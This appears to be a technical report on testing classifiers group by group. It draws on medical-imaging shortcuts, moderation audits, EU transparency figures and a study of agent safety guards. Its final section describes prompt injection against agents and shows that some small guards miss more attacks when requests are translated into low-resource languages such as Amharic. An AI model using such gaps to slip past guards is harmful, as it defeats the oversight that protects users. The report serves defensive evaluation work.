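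The pattern has recurred in newer models. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) examines large models that developers train on many medical images and then adapt to particular tasks. It reports that when researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each model, most did well on small collapsed lungs with a chest tube, but none did better than chance on small ones without a tube. Results improved when the researchers retrained the models themselves.

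But not every program depends on chest tubes to detect a collapsed lung. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial program that the University of Tokyo Hospital has used since 2023, with CT scans as the reference. The program caught 76 of 114 collapsed lungs. Its sensitivity was 68% with a tube and 66% without, although a sample this small can't rule out a moderate effect. An auditor who read only the 38 misses might have suspected that the program relied on tubes, because 22 of the missed lungs had none, but 42 of the 76 it caught had none either.

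The size of the collapse did affect sensitivity. The program caught 97.4% of large collapses and 44.9% of small ones. Doctors can often manage a small collapse without inserting a tube, so the subgroup with the low sensitivity was usually the less urgent one. All the patients were lying down for their X-rays, which makes a collapsed lung harder to see, so the figures may not apply to patients who can stand.

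A performance gap caused by a treatment mark, such as a chest drain, can also seem to come from a demographic difference. Earlier researchers found that models detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports a significant gap between men and women in data with the natural mix of drains, but none after balancing the data by drain presence. A tester who had labelled only sex would have found a real disparity and could easily have attributed it to anatomy. Labelling drains as well points to a cause that a developer can address.

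### Cheaper ways to label a subgroup

Radiologists' time is expensive, but non-experts can label chest drains because the drains are easy to recognise. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses drain labels that non-experts made by hand for 3,709 X-rays of collapsed lungs. That set contained no X-rays without a collapse, so the paper takes drain labels for those from a model that other researchers had trained on the hand-labelled images.

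In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent designed the drain detector, which took 30 minutes to train on one graphics card. On held-out images, the detector found every drain and was 97.1% accurate. The researchers then used it to label whole datasets, including images from other hospitals, where they had not checked its labels by hand.

Such a detector is also a proxy, and its errors can hide the failure the tester is looking for. If drained cases end up in the undrained group, they make the model's performance on that group look better than it is. The researchers set the detector's threshold low so that it would rarely miss a drain. This wrongly excludes a few undrained patients from the group, but that is reasonable when undrained patients are the ones in danger.

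### Failures in systems already in use

Hospitals' written reports can also supply labels with little extra work. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, used keywords in mammography reports to identify women who had had breast surgery or who had a biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a tissue sample. Together these women accounted for 21% of the 24,427 screening examinations at Johns Hopkins, where radiologists were already using the tool. The table shows the tool's performance when only its highest risk category counts as a flag.

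| Group | Examinations | Cancers | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19,287 | 164 | 49.4% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Breast surgery | 2,647 | 21 | 42.9% | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Biopsy clip only | 2,493 | 20 | 40.0% | 6.2% | 4.9% |

The false-positive rate over all examinations works out at 3.4%, which doesn't show that it more than doubles in a fifth of them. Unlike the chest drains, these traces of earlier treatment seem to cause false alarms rather than misses. The differences in sensitivity were not significant, but with so few cancers the study could not rule out a large drop. For women who had had surgery, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 24.5% to 63.5%. These women were also older and more often had dense breasts, so surgery may not explain the whole increase in false alarms.

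Labelling images only by scanner manufacturer can hide differences between models from the same manufacturer. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system on past examinations of 115,973 women in the UK. They found no systematic disparity by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, and performance was similar across three scanner manufacturers. But the system would have called back 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic scanner, compared with 6.3% on an older Hologic model. Only 4,692 women had been examined on the newer scanner and 77,840 on the older one, so the combined rate was about 6.6%, close to the rate for the older model alone.

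Kelly and colleagues next ran the system at 12 London sites without letting it influence care. At the threshold chosen from older data, it would have called back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers called back 3.8% and 5.3%. The team then chose a stricter threshold, which lowered the system's rates to 6.7% and 10%. They attribute the excess to a change in the images or patients between 2016, when the older data were collected, and 2023. They don't establish whether newer scanners were responsible.

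The reassuring demographic results deserve some caution. A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, also found no notable subgroup differences, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 women with cancer. Because cancer is rare, even a study of 45,602 women can have too few cases to measure sensitivity well in each group.

Other commercial products also perform differently depending on the type of disease. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of 45 studies, reports a sensitivity of about 90% for commercial programs that detect bleeding inside the skull. The hardest type to detect was epidural haematoma, where blood collects between the skull and the brain's outer lining, and the easiest was bleeding within the brain itself. In *Default-threshold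 operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a chest X-ray program did best on conspicuous findings such as fractures and worse on subtle or diffuse ones, and its results varied between hospitals.

### What regulators ask for and what manufacturers publish

In draft guidance for AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration warned that "acceptable performance in certain subgroups may mask lower performance in other subgroups". Under the draft, manufacturers should generally analyse results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, hospital, equipment and other relevant confounding factors. The device's labelling should explain how performance differs across important subgroups. Chest drains would count as a confounding factor, but the analysis would cover them only if the manufacturer thought to include them.

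However, under the guidance, a manufacturer needs enough patients for a statistically reliable result in a subgroup only if it makes a specific claim about performance there. Otherwise the FDA asks for "reasonable numbers", so a manufacturer without such claims could follow the guidance and still publish figures too uncertain to reveal a failure. The recommendations are also not binding. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the document was still a draft in October 2026, and finalising it was one of the agency's priorities for the next twelve months.

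One federal regulation, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, already requires a test set with enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each, with confidence intervals. Its examples include patients with other diseases and images acquired in different ways, but it leaves manufacturers to decide which cohorts are important. The product's labelling must also summarise results by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

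Published results by subgroup remain uncommon. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 studies of 252 commercial radiology AI products. Only 77 gave both the size of at least one demographic subgroup and the product's performance on it. More recent studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup performance. Walston and colleagues point out that neither FDA approval nor the European CE mark shows that a product is safe for a particular subgroup.

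They also calculate how much an overall figure leaves open. Sensitivity for one widely studied chest X-ray product averaged 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. If women also made up 47% of the patients with disease, the lowest possible sensitivity for women would be

1 − (1 − 0.84) / 0.47 ≈ 66%.

It could be zero for a group that supplied 14% of the cases, which was the typical share of Asian patients in the datasets that recorded race or ethnicity.

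Regulators' public documents are no more detailed. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports that 95.5% of devices lacked demographic information about the patients in their studies, and 91.3% lacked any assessment of bias. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found race or ethnicity in 15.5% of the summaries for the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product in Japan with published results by age, sex or ethnicity, though three products (15%) had results by scanner manufacturer. Companies may have given regulators more information than these documents contain, but hospitals can't use unpublished figures to choose between products.

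### Choosing which subgroups to label

Testers can't label every subgroup, so they need a way to choose which to label first. The imaging results suggest four questions to guide that choice, and these apply equally well to a safety classifier that sorts messages into harmful and harmless.

| Question | Medical imaging | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Which misses would do the most harm? | Collapsed lungs that nobody has treated | Requests for help with a violent attack |
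| Which kinds of case are rare? | Cervical hip fractures | Languages or attack styles with few examples |
| How did the cases get their labels? | Routine reports that leave out worn joints | User reports, keyword filters, or reviewers reading a translation |
| What marks has earlier handling left? | Chest drains and biopsy clips | Wording copied from known attacks, or quotations of earlier abuse |

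Testers should consider severity first, because the other questions help predict where a proxy will fail but not whether the failure matters. If a severe subgroup is also rare, a random sample of messages will contain too few examples of it, so the tester should deliberately collect more. The tester should report these extra cases in the subgroup's own results, because adding them to the overall figure without reweighting would give the subgroup too much weight.

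Suppose reviewers label threats carefully but rarely mark routine insults as harmful. The insults would be under-labelled, like degenerative disease in the limb X-rays, and a classifier trained on those labels would learn to let many of them through. Testing it against labels from the same reviewers would not reveal the problem. The tester could instead ask a second group of reviewers to label a sample of insults from scratch, then count how many the first group had wrongly passed as harmless.

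Signs that someone has already dealt with a case are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a developer collects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and most of them reuse a few well-known templates. A familiar template is then such a sign, as a chest drain is in an X-ray. A classifier could score well by recognising the templates, but it might miss the same request in plain words or disguised in a new way. To check, the tester would label every harmful message by whether it uses a known template and compare the classifier's sensitivity on the two groups.

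Harmless messages also need subgroup labels, because the biopsy clips had their effect among the negative cases. A person who reports a threat to a moderator may quote it word for word, and a journalist may describe an attack in detail. If the classifier reacts to the wording, its false-positive rate could be far higher for people reporting threats and for journalists than for everyone else. Labelling only the harmful messages by subgroup would not reveal this difference.

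For schema completion, the developer would ask people who know the different kinds of harm, including fluent speakers of each language and specialists who study attacks, to list the subgroups. The developer would then use an error audit to look for subgroups they had left out. A reviewer who noticed, for example, that many of the missed messages switch language halfway through would label the caught messages for the same feature before drawing any conclusion. The developer also needs to repeat the audit more often than a hospital would, because attackers change their methods once a classifier starts to block them.

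## Choosing measures that show a failing subgroup, with examples from content moderation

A tester who computes only a separate AUC for each labeled subgroup can't tell whether the classifier scores a whole subgroup too high or too low. This matters in content moderation because a platform usually applies one threshold to everyone.

### How little a small group affects the overall AUC

AUC compares a random harmful post with a random harmless one, and the two may come from different groups. Write p_g for group g's share of all harmful posts, n_h for group h's share of all harmless posts, and AUC(g, h) for the probability that a harmful post from g scores above a harmless post from h. The chance of drawing such a pair is p_g × n_h, so

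AUC = Σ p_g × n_h × AUC(g, h),

where the sum runs over every pair of groups, including each group paired with itself.

With one subgroup and a "background" of all other posts, the sum has four terms. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the three terms that involve the subgroup. BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative" and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive". The weights below are for a subgroup with 5% of the harmful posts and 5% of the harmless ones.

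| Measure | Harmful posts from | Harmless posts from | Weight | A low value warns of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Subgroup | Subgroup | 0.25% | Poor separation within the subgroup |
| BPSN AUC | Background | Subgroup | 4.75% | False alarms in the subgroup |
| BNSP AUC | Subgroup | Background | 4.75% | Missed harm in the subgroup |
| Background AUC | Background | Background | 90.25% | Poor separation elsewhere |

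If the subgroup AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.5 and nothing else changed, the overall AUC would fall by about 0.001. Even a drop in BPSN AUC from 0.95 to 0.60 would lower the overall AUC by less than 0.02.

### What the three measures showed on real comments

Borkan and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. Perspective scores comments for toxicity, which is roughly rudeness that would make people leave a discussion. The team's subgroups consist of comments that mention an identity, regardless of who wrote them.

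They first compared two versions of Perspective on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates, half of them toxic. In the earlier version, sentences containing the word "homosexual" had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 and a BNSP AUC of 1.00, but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. The classifier could tell toxic sentences with that word from harmless ones, but it scored all of them so high that a harmless one outscored a toxic background sentence more than half the time. A tester who computed only the subgroup AUC would have seen almost nothing wrong. The overall AUC would not have helped much either, because if the 50 identity terms in the test appeared equally often, the pairs behind the 0.43 made up only about 2% of all pairs and lowered the overall AUC by about 0.01.

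Jigsaw added harmless comments that mention the affected identities to the training data for the later version. The BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay".

Template sentences are much simpler than what people write, so the team also collected 1.8 million comments from online forums. Crowd workers labelled all of them for toxicity and 450,000 for the identities mentioned. Both versions scored lower on these comments than on the templates, and their scores varied more between identities. BNSP AUCs were generally higher than subgroup and BPSN AUCs, so the main risk was flagging harmless comments as toxic. The bias was strongest for comments about Black, gay and Jewish people, and weakest for comments about men, Christians and Asian people.

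The earlier version did worst on comments under 100 characters. Its scores for toxic and harmless short comments about gay people overlapped almost completely. The later version did better on short comments for most identities. The exceptions included comments about Black and Asian people, for which Jigsaw had added no extra harmless examples. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less, so the fix may not have carried over to longer comments.

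Unlike precision, the three AUCs don't depend on how common harm is in each group. This matters because 28% of the labelled comments about homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments.

The AUCs can still miss a shift in scores that is too small to put harmless posts above harmful ones. Borkan and colleagues add the average equality gap, which compares subgroup and background posts with the same label. For harmless posts, it is one half minus the probability that a random background post outscores a random subgroup post, so 0 means no shift. In the later version of Perspective, "bisexual" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99 but a gap of 0.41, meaning that a harmless sentence with that word outscored a harmless background sentence about 91% of the time. Whether this matters depends on the threshold. A platform that removes only the highest-scoring posts may be unaffected, but one that sends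 borderline posts to a reviewer will send many more that mention bisexual people.

### What one shared threshold does

AUCs don't give the error rates at the threshold a platform has chosen. In the invented two-language example from the start of the report, a classifier catches 855 of 900 harmful messages in the majority language and 40 of 100 in the minority language. Suppose it also flags 162 of the 8,100 harmless messages in the majority language and 90 of the 900 in the minority language.

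| Language | Flagged | Harmful among them | Precision | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1,017 | 855 | 84% | 95% | 2% |
| Minority | 130 | 40 | 31% | 40% | 10% |
| Both | 1,147 | 895 | 78% | 89.5% | 2.8% |

More than two thirds of the flags in the minority language are mistakes. This doesn't show in the overall precision because only 11% of all flags are in that language.

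A separate threshold for the minority language would not close the gap. Raising a threshold never increases sensitivity or the false-positive rate, and lowering it never decreases either. To reach 95% sensitivity in the minority language, the platform would have to accept a false-positive rate of at least 10%, and cutting that rate to 2% would leave sensitivity at 40% or lower. When both error rates are worse in one group, the classifier is worse at telling harmful messages from harmless ones there, and it needs better training or human help.

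A shift in a subgroup's scores, by contrast, can leave the AUC within that subgroup unchanged. Suppose that in one language harmless messages score 0 on average and harmful ones 3, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the platform flags everything above 1.5, sensitivity is 93% and the false-positive rate is 7%. In a second language the classifier separates messages equally well, but every score is one point lower, so sensitivity drops to 69% and the false-positive rate to 0.6%. The AUC within each language is 0.983, so comparing those two figures would not reveal the shift. The BNSP AUC for the second language is 0.92, which points to missed harm. If the second language supplies 5% of both the harmful and the harmless messages, the overall AUC is 0.981, only 0.002 lower than without the shift.

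In this case, a threshold one point lower for the second language would fix the problem entirely. The tester should therefore look at each group's error rates at the threshold in use, and also at the three AUCs to find out what kind of failure causes a gap. The same applies to the guards that developers put around language models.

### An audit of five commercial services

Many websites buy moderation services instead of building their own. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five such services that score text for hate or toxicity, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw (Perspective). They sent about five million queries between March and August 2024. They had no access to the models' inner workings, so they could see only the scores.

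The test posts came from four public English datasets. Civil Comments (the collection that Borkan and colleagues released) and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen contain mostly implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes or insinuation without slurs. People wrote the posts in SBIC, while a language model generated many of those in ToxiGen.

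| Service | Harmless posts flagged, Civil Comments | Harmless posts flagged, HateXplain | Hateful posts missed, Civil Comments | Hateful posts missed, SBIC | Hateful posts missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 25.1% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 1.8% | 22.4% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 28.1% | 42.0% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 25.6% | 53.4% | Unclear |
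| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 20.9% | 55.0% | 75.4% |

The paper gives OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen as 33.2%, but the accuracy it reports for the same test implies about 54%.

All five services missed a larger share of hateful posts in the two implicit datasets than in Civil Comments. The datasets also differ in length, source and definition of hate, so implicitness may not explain the whole difference. Perspective's threshold was a large part of its problem. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, and it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless posts, so a lower threshold would have caught more hate with a modest increase in false positives. Google's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.65, which is low enough that any threshold would miss many hateful posts or flag many harmless ones.

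Jigsaw's documentation reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues got 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets. A customer who relied on Jigsaw's figures would have expected much better results on other kinds of hate than Perspective gave.

The audit measured results for each target group with "pinned AUC", the AUC on a test set in which half the posts are about the group and half are drawn at random from the whole dataset. These are the figures for Civil Comments.

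| Posts about | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx people | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Disabled people | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Women | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Asian people | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Jewish people | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Muslims | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
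| Black people | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Pinned AUC gives a small group much more weight than ordinary AUC does. But when harmful and harmless posts are equally common, it mixes the four comparisons from the first table in roughly equal parts, so a low value doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. Borkan and colleagues had already criticised the measure for this. The ranking of groups by pinned AUC also depends on the dataset. On HateXplain, posts about LGBTQIA+ people had the highest pinned AUC of any group for Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

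The false-positive rates are easier to interpret. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless posts about Jewish people. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless posts.

Differences between groups could arise because one group's posts are harder to judge. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the identity term in each sentence, for example replacing a minority group with the majority one. Most minority terms raised the score. "Gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Terms for Latinx people usually lowered it slightly. The training data may explain this pattern. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained one of the audit's neutral minority terms were hateful. A model trained on such data can use the identity term as a shortcut, much as the X-ray model used chest drains.

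Two of the researchers then read a random 5% of the errors on HateXplain and ToxiGen (928 false alarms and 1,086 misses) and sorted them by type. Counter-speech, in which someone answers or condemns hate, made up 6% to 9% of each service's false alarms. Dialect, mainly African-American English, made up 1% to 7%. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up 10% of OpenAI's false alarms, 6% of Amazon's and 4% of Microsoft's, but none of Google's or Perspective's. Implicit hate made up 19% to 28% of the misses.

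These are shares of the errors, not error rates, because the readers didn't label the posts that the services got right. Some of the dataset's labels were also questionable. The two readers disagreed with them for 2% to 13% of the false alarms and 7% to 12% of the misses, and were unsure about many more.

All five companies may have changed their models since 2024, so the audit is more useful for deciding which kinds of failure to test for than for choosing which service to buy now.

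### Eight languages and the case for triage

Roughly half of the content in the audit's datasets was hateful, a higher share than on any real platform. If hate made up 0.29% of posts, Amazon's error rates on Civil Comments would give a precision of about 3% instead of 92%.

The 0.29% comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). The team took all 375 million public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022 and drew a random sample of 30,000 in each of eight languages. Three native speakers labelled each sampled tweet under Twitter's own hate speech policy. The team then tested publicly available classifiers, and Perspective did best in all eight languages.

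They measured performance with average precision, which averages a classifier's precision over the thresholds at which it catches additional hateful tweets. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of tweets that are hateful, so the fourth column of the table divides the classifier's average precision by that share. The last column shows how many of the hateful tweets had disappeared five months later.

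| Language | Hateful tweets | Average precision | Multiple of chance | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 | 51 | 36 of 181 (20%) |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 | 87 | 17 of 97 (18%) |
| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 | 197 | 3 of 32 (9%) |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 | 49 | 12 of 74 (16%) |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 | 57 | 15 of 58 (26%) |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 | 32 | 17 of 76 (22%) |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 | 65 | 9 of 37 (24%) |
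| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 | 4 | 35 of 151 (23%) |

Average precision rises with the share of hateful tweets, so it isn't enough by itself to compare languages fairly. Arabic and Indonesian have the same average precision, although hateful tweets were twice as common in Arabic. Turkish is the clearest failure. Hateful tweets were more common in Turkish than in any other language except French, but the best classifier's average precision was still only about four times that of a random ranking.

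A single figure for English may also hide differences between countries. In separate samples from four countries where English dominates the platform, average precision ranged from 0.05 in Nigeria to 0.28 in India, although hate was about three times as common in the Indian sample.

The removal rates don't show that Twitter treated some languages worse. The study had so few hateful tweets per language that it could not detect differences smaller than about 18 to 26 percentage points. The overall result is more certain. Of the hateful tweets, 20.4% were gone, only slightly more than the share of comparable harmless tweets, while 56% of scams were gone. Users probably deleted some of the missing tweets themselves.

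No threshold in any language could catch most of the hate without also flagging many tweets that weren't hate. Many of these false alarms were insults that didn't target a protected group. GPT-5.1, which had to give a yes-or-no answer for each tweet, caught a large share of the hate but with very low precision. Stronger models have appeared since and may do better.

Tonneau and colleagues nevertheless defend classifiers for deciding what human reviewers read first. On average, half of all hateful tweets were in the top-scoring 3.2%. Out of 10,000 tweets, reviewers would read about 320 to find 14 or 15 of the 29 hateful ones. Automatically deleting all 320 would remove about 20 acceptable tweets for every hateful one, whereas reviewers could remove only the hateful ones.

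The researchers simulated this arrangement, with reviewers starting from the tweets that combined high hate scores with many early likes, replies and shares. At the staffing levels the company reported in 2023, it would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. That average again hides large differences, with a meaningful reduction for English, French and German users and almost none for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese users. Preventing 80% of this engagement would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages together, partly because the classifiers rank tweets so poorly in some languages.

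The simulation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and act before more people see the tweet, though it also allows a generous three reviewers per tweet, which raises the cost estimate. Triage also depends on how the classifier ranks tweets. A tweet with a low score never reaches a reviewer, so if the classifier ranks implicit hate or Turkish hate near the bottom, even careful reviewers will not see it. For triage, the tester should therefore measure what share of the harmful posts in each group ranks high enough for reviewers to have time to read them.

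### What EU law makes platforms publish

Outsiders can rarely run tests like these on a platform's own classifiers, but the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must break these down by each of the EU's 24 official languages. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) supplies a common template for reporting accuracy, precision and recall (another name for sensitivity), with separate rows for each type of moderation system.

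Large platforms first used the template in reports covering the second half of 2025, which were due by the end of February 2026. Checkstep, a company that sells moderation software, says a second batch followed in August. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first batch for eight social media platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. The paper lists LinkedIn as reporting figures for 22 languages, but elsewhere describes its figures as broken down by country.

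The platforms' overall figures are hard to take at face value. If accuracy A, precision P and recall R all describe the same set of items, they determine what share of those items broke the rules:

share = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P).

The formula follows from adding up the two kinds of error. Misses make up share × (1 − R) of all items, false alarms make up share × R × (1/P − 1), and together they equal 1 − A. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for each platform.

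| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Over 100% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
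| YouTube, users' content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | About 59% |

A share above 100% is impossible, so Snapchat's three figures can't describe one set of items. They may be averages over different systems or countries. The shares for TikTok, X and Pinterest are possible, but it is implausible that most posts on those platforms break the rules. If each platform's figures describe a single set, that set probably consists largely of posts the platform had already singled out. In that case, TikTok's 94% recall would not mean that its systems catch 94% of the rule-breaking videos on the platform.

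YouTube's figures for users' content look more like results from ordinary posts. Automated moderation was right about 99% of the time but caught only about 0.15% of the content that broke the rules. YouTube reported some of its automated moderation figures as ranges, so the exact value is uncertain.

The European Commission points out that the common format makes it easy to compare how many moderation decisions platforms take. Comparing their accuracy would be misleading if one platform tested on ordinary posts and another on posts it already suspected. Comparing accuracy between languages would be misleading for the same reason if a platform drew its German sample at random and its Maltese sample from user reports.

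The law requires a breakdown only by language, not by counter-speech, dialect or the group a post is about, so even complete figures would leave out most of the failures in the audit. Some platforms also lack the language labels needed for this breakdown. Snapchat explained that it reports by country because it generally doesn't record the language of a post.

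## Testing language-model guards, judges and reward models group by group

A guard may do worse on Turkish messages than on English ones because the Turkish messages in the test are harder to judge. A tester can rule this out by changing one property of each test case and running the guard again, much as Hartmann and colleagues did when they swapped identity terms. If the correct answer stays the same, a different verdict must come from the changed property or from randomness in the guard.

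### A controlled test of language

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) applied this design to guards for agents. Agents are language models that act through tools, for example by sending an email or making a payment. Before each action, the guard reads the user's request, the record of the agent's actions so far and the proposed next action, which it blocks if it classifies it as unsafe. A common danger is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read.

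Demirkiran and Ernstberger work at Kontext, a security company. Their test set, LinguaGuardBench, takes 1,220 labelled steps from an existing benchmark, 868 safe and 352 unsafe. The steps come from 589 recorded runs of an agent doing banking, travel and office tasks, and those runs started from only 58 different user requests. They translated the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left the rest of each record unchanged, so the proposed action is as safe or unsafe as before.

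Language models can also change their verdicts for trivial reasons, so the test includes a placebo: the English request with slightly different spacing. Write F for the flip rate, the share of steps on which the guard's verdict differs from its verdict on the original request. Then

language effect = F(translation) − F(placebo).

ShieldAgent, one of four guards in the test that developers built specifically for agents, changed 12.1% of its verdicts in Swahili and 1.6% under the placebo, so the language effect is 10.5 percentage points. The subtraction can change the picture completely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts when a person reworded the requests in English, which looks worse than ShieldAgent in Swahili, but it changed 12.7% under the placebo too. (Subtracting slightly understates the effect, since a random flip can also undo a flip that the translation caused.)

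A second control separates the effect of language from that of wording, using six English versions of each request: one with typing errors, four written by a language model in different styles, and one written by a person. On these versions, no general-purpose guard changed its verdicts more than 1.4 points above its placebo rate. ShieldAgent's figure was 3.5 points, but its average effect across the five translations was 7.7 points.

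The flip rate measures instability, and a guard can flip many verdicts without making more errors overall, so the researchers also report how sensitivity and the false-positive rate change.

### Which guards got worse, and how

Among nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average language effect was 1.5 points in French, 2.1 in German, 3.1 in Turkish, 4.2 in Swahili and 4.4 in Amharic. The effect was larger in languages with less available data. The direction of the errors differed between guards, as this selection shows (changes are in percentage points).

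| Guard | Parameters | Sensitivity in English | Change, Turkish | Change, Amharic | False-positive rate in English | Change, Turkish | Change, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Undisclosed | 97.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Undisclosed | 98.8% | −0.4 | Not tested | 7.2% | +0.5 | Not tested |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 30 billion | 97.7% | +0.3 | +1.7 | 33.8% | +4.1 | +5.0 |
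| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.3% | +2.0 | +2.8 |
| TS-Guard | 7.6 billion | 89.2% | −3.1 | +0.3 | 7.1% | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| ShieldAgent | 7 billion | 91.8% | −1.4 | +1.7 | 43.8% | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 9 billion | 54.0% | −4.3 | −7.4 | 17.2% | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| Safiron | 8 billion | 41.2% | −3.4 | −3.1 | 18.3% | +0.2 | −0.6 |

Most of the mid-sized open models blocked more harmless steps. For Nemotron 3.5 in Amharic, the increase amounts to about 43 of the 868 safe steps. Some small guards missed more attacks instead. Nemotron Nano 9B already missed nearly half of them in English, and in Amharic it missed more than half. ShieldAgent's errors actually fell, because it stopped blocking some harmless steps that it had wrongly blocked in English. (ShieldAgent and Safiron judge the whole record up to the proposed action, so their error rates aren't comparable with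 those of the other guards, but the changes within each guard are informative.)

The leading models barely shifted. Gemini 3.8 Flash had no shift in any of the five languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant shift in German, French or Turkish. Gemini was the only leading model tested in Swahili and Amharic, so there is little evidence about the others in those two languages, where the smaller guards had the most trouble.

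Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that size helps predict the type of failure, since every significant loss of sensitivity occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. But the data can't separate the effect of size from that of weak initial performance, because the four guards with significant losses had also caught fewer than 87% of attacks in English, whereas every guard with 12 billion parameters or more had caught over 90%.

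### One request can account for a whole language gap

The agent takes many steps for each request, so one translated sentence can affect dozens of verdicts. A larger Gemma model, with 26 billion parameters, caught every attack in both English and Turkish, but its false-positive rate was 2.9 points higher in Turkish, or about 25 more harmless steps blocked. One request, a numbered list of tasks that begins with a question about appointments, covers 69 steps. Gemma blocked 62% of them in English and 97% in Turkish, a difference of about 24 steps. These additional steps must have been harmless, because Gemma already blocked every unsafe one in English, so this request accounts for nearly all of the net increase.

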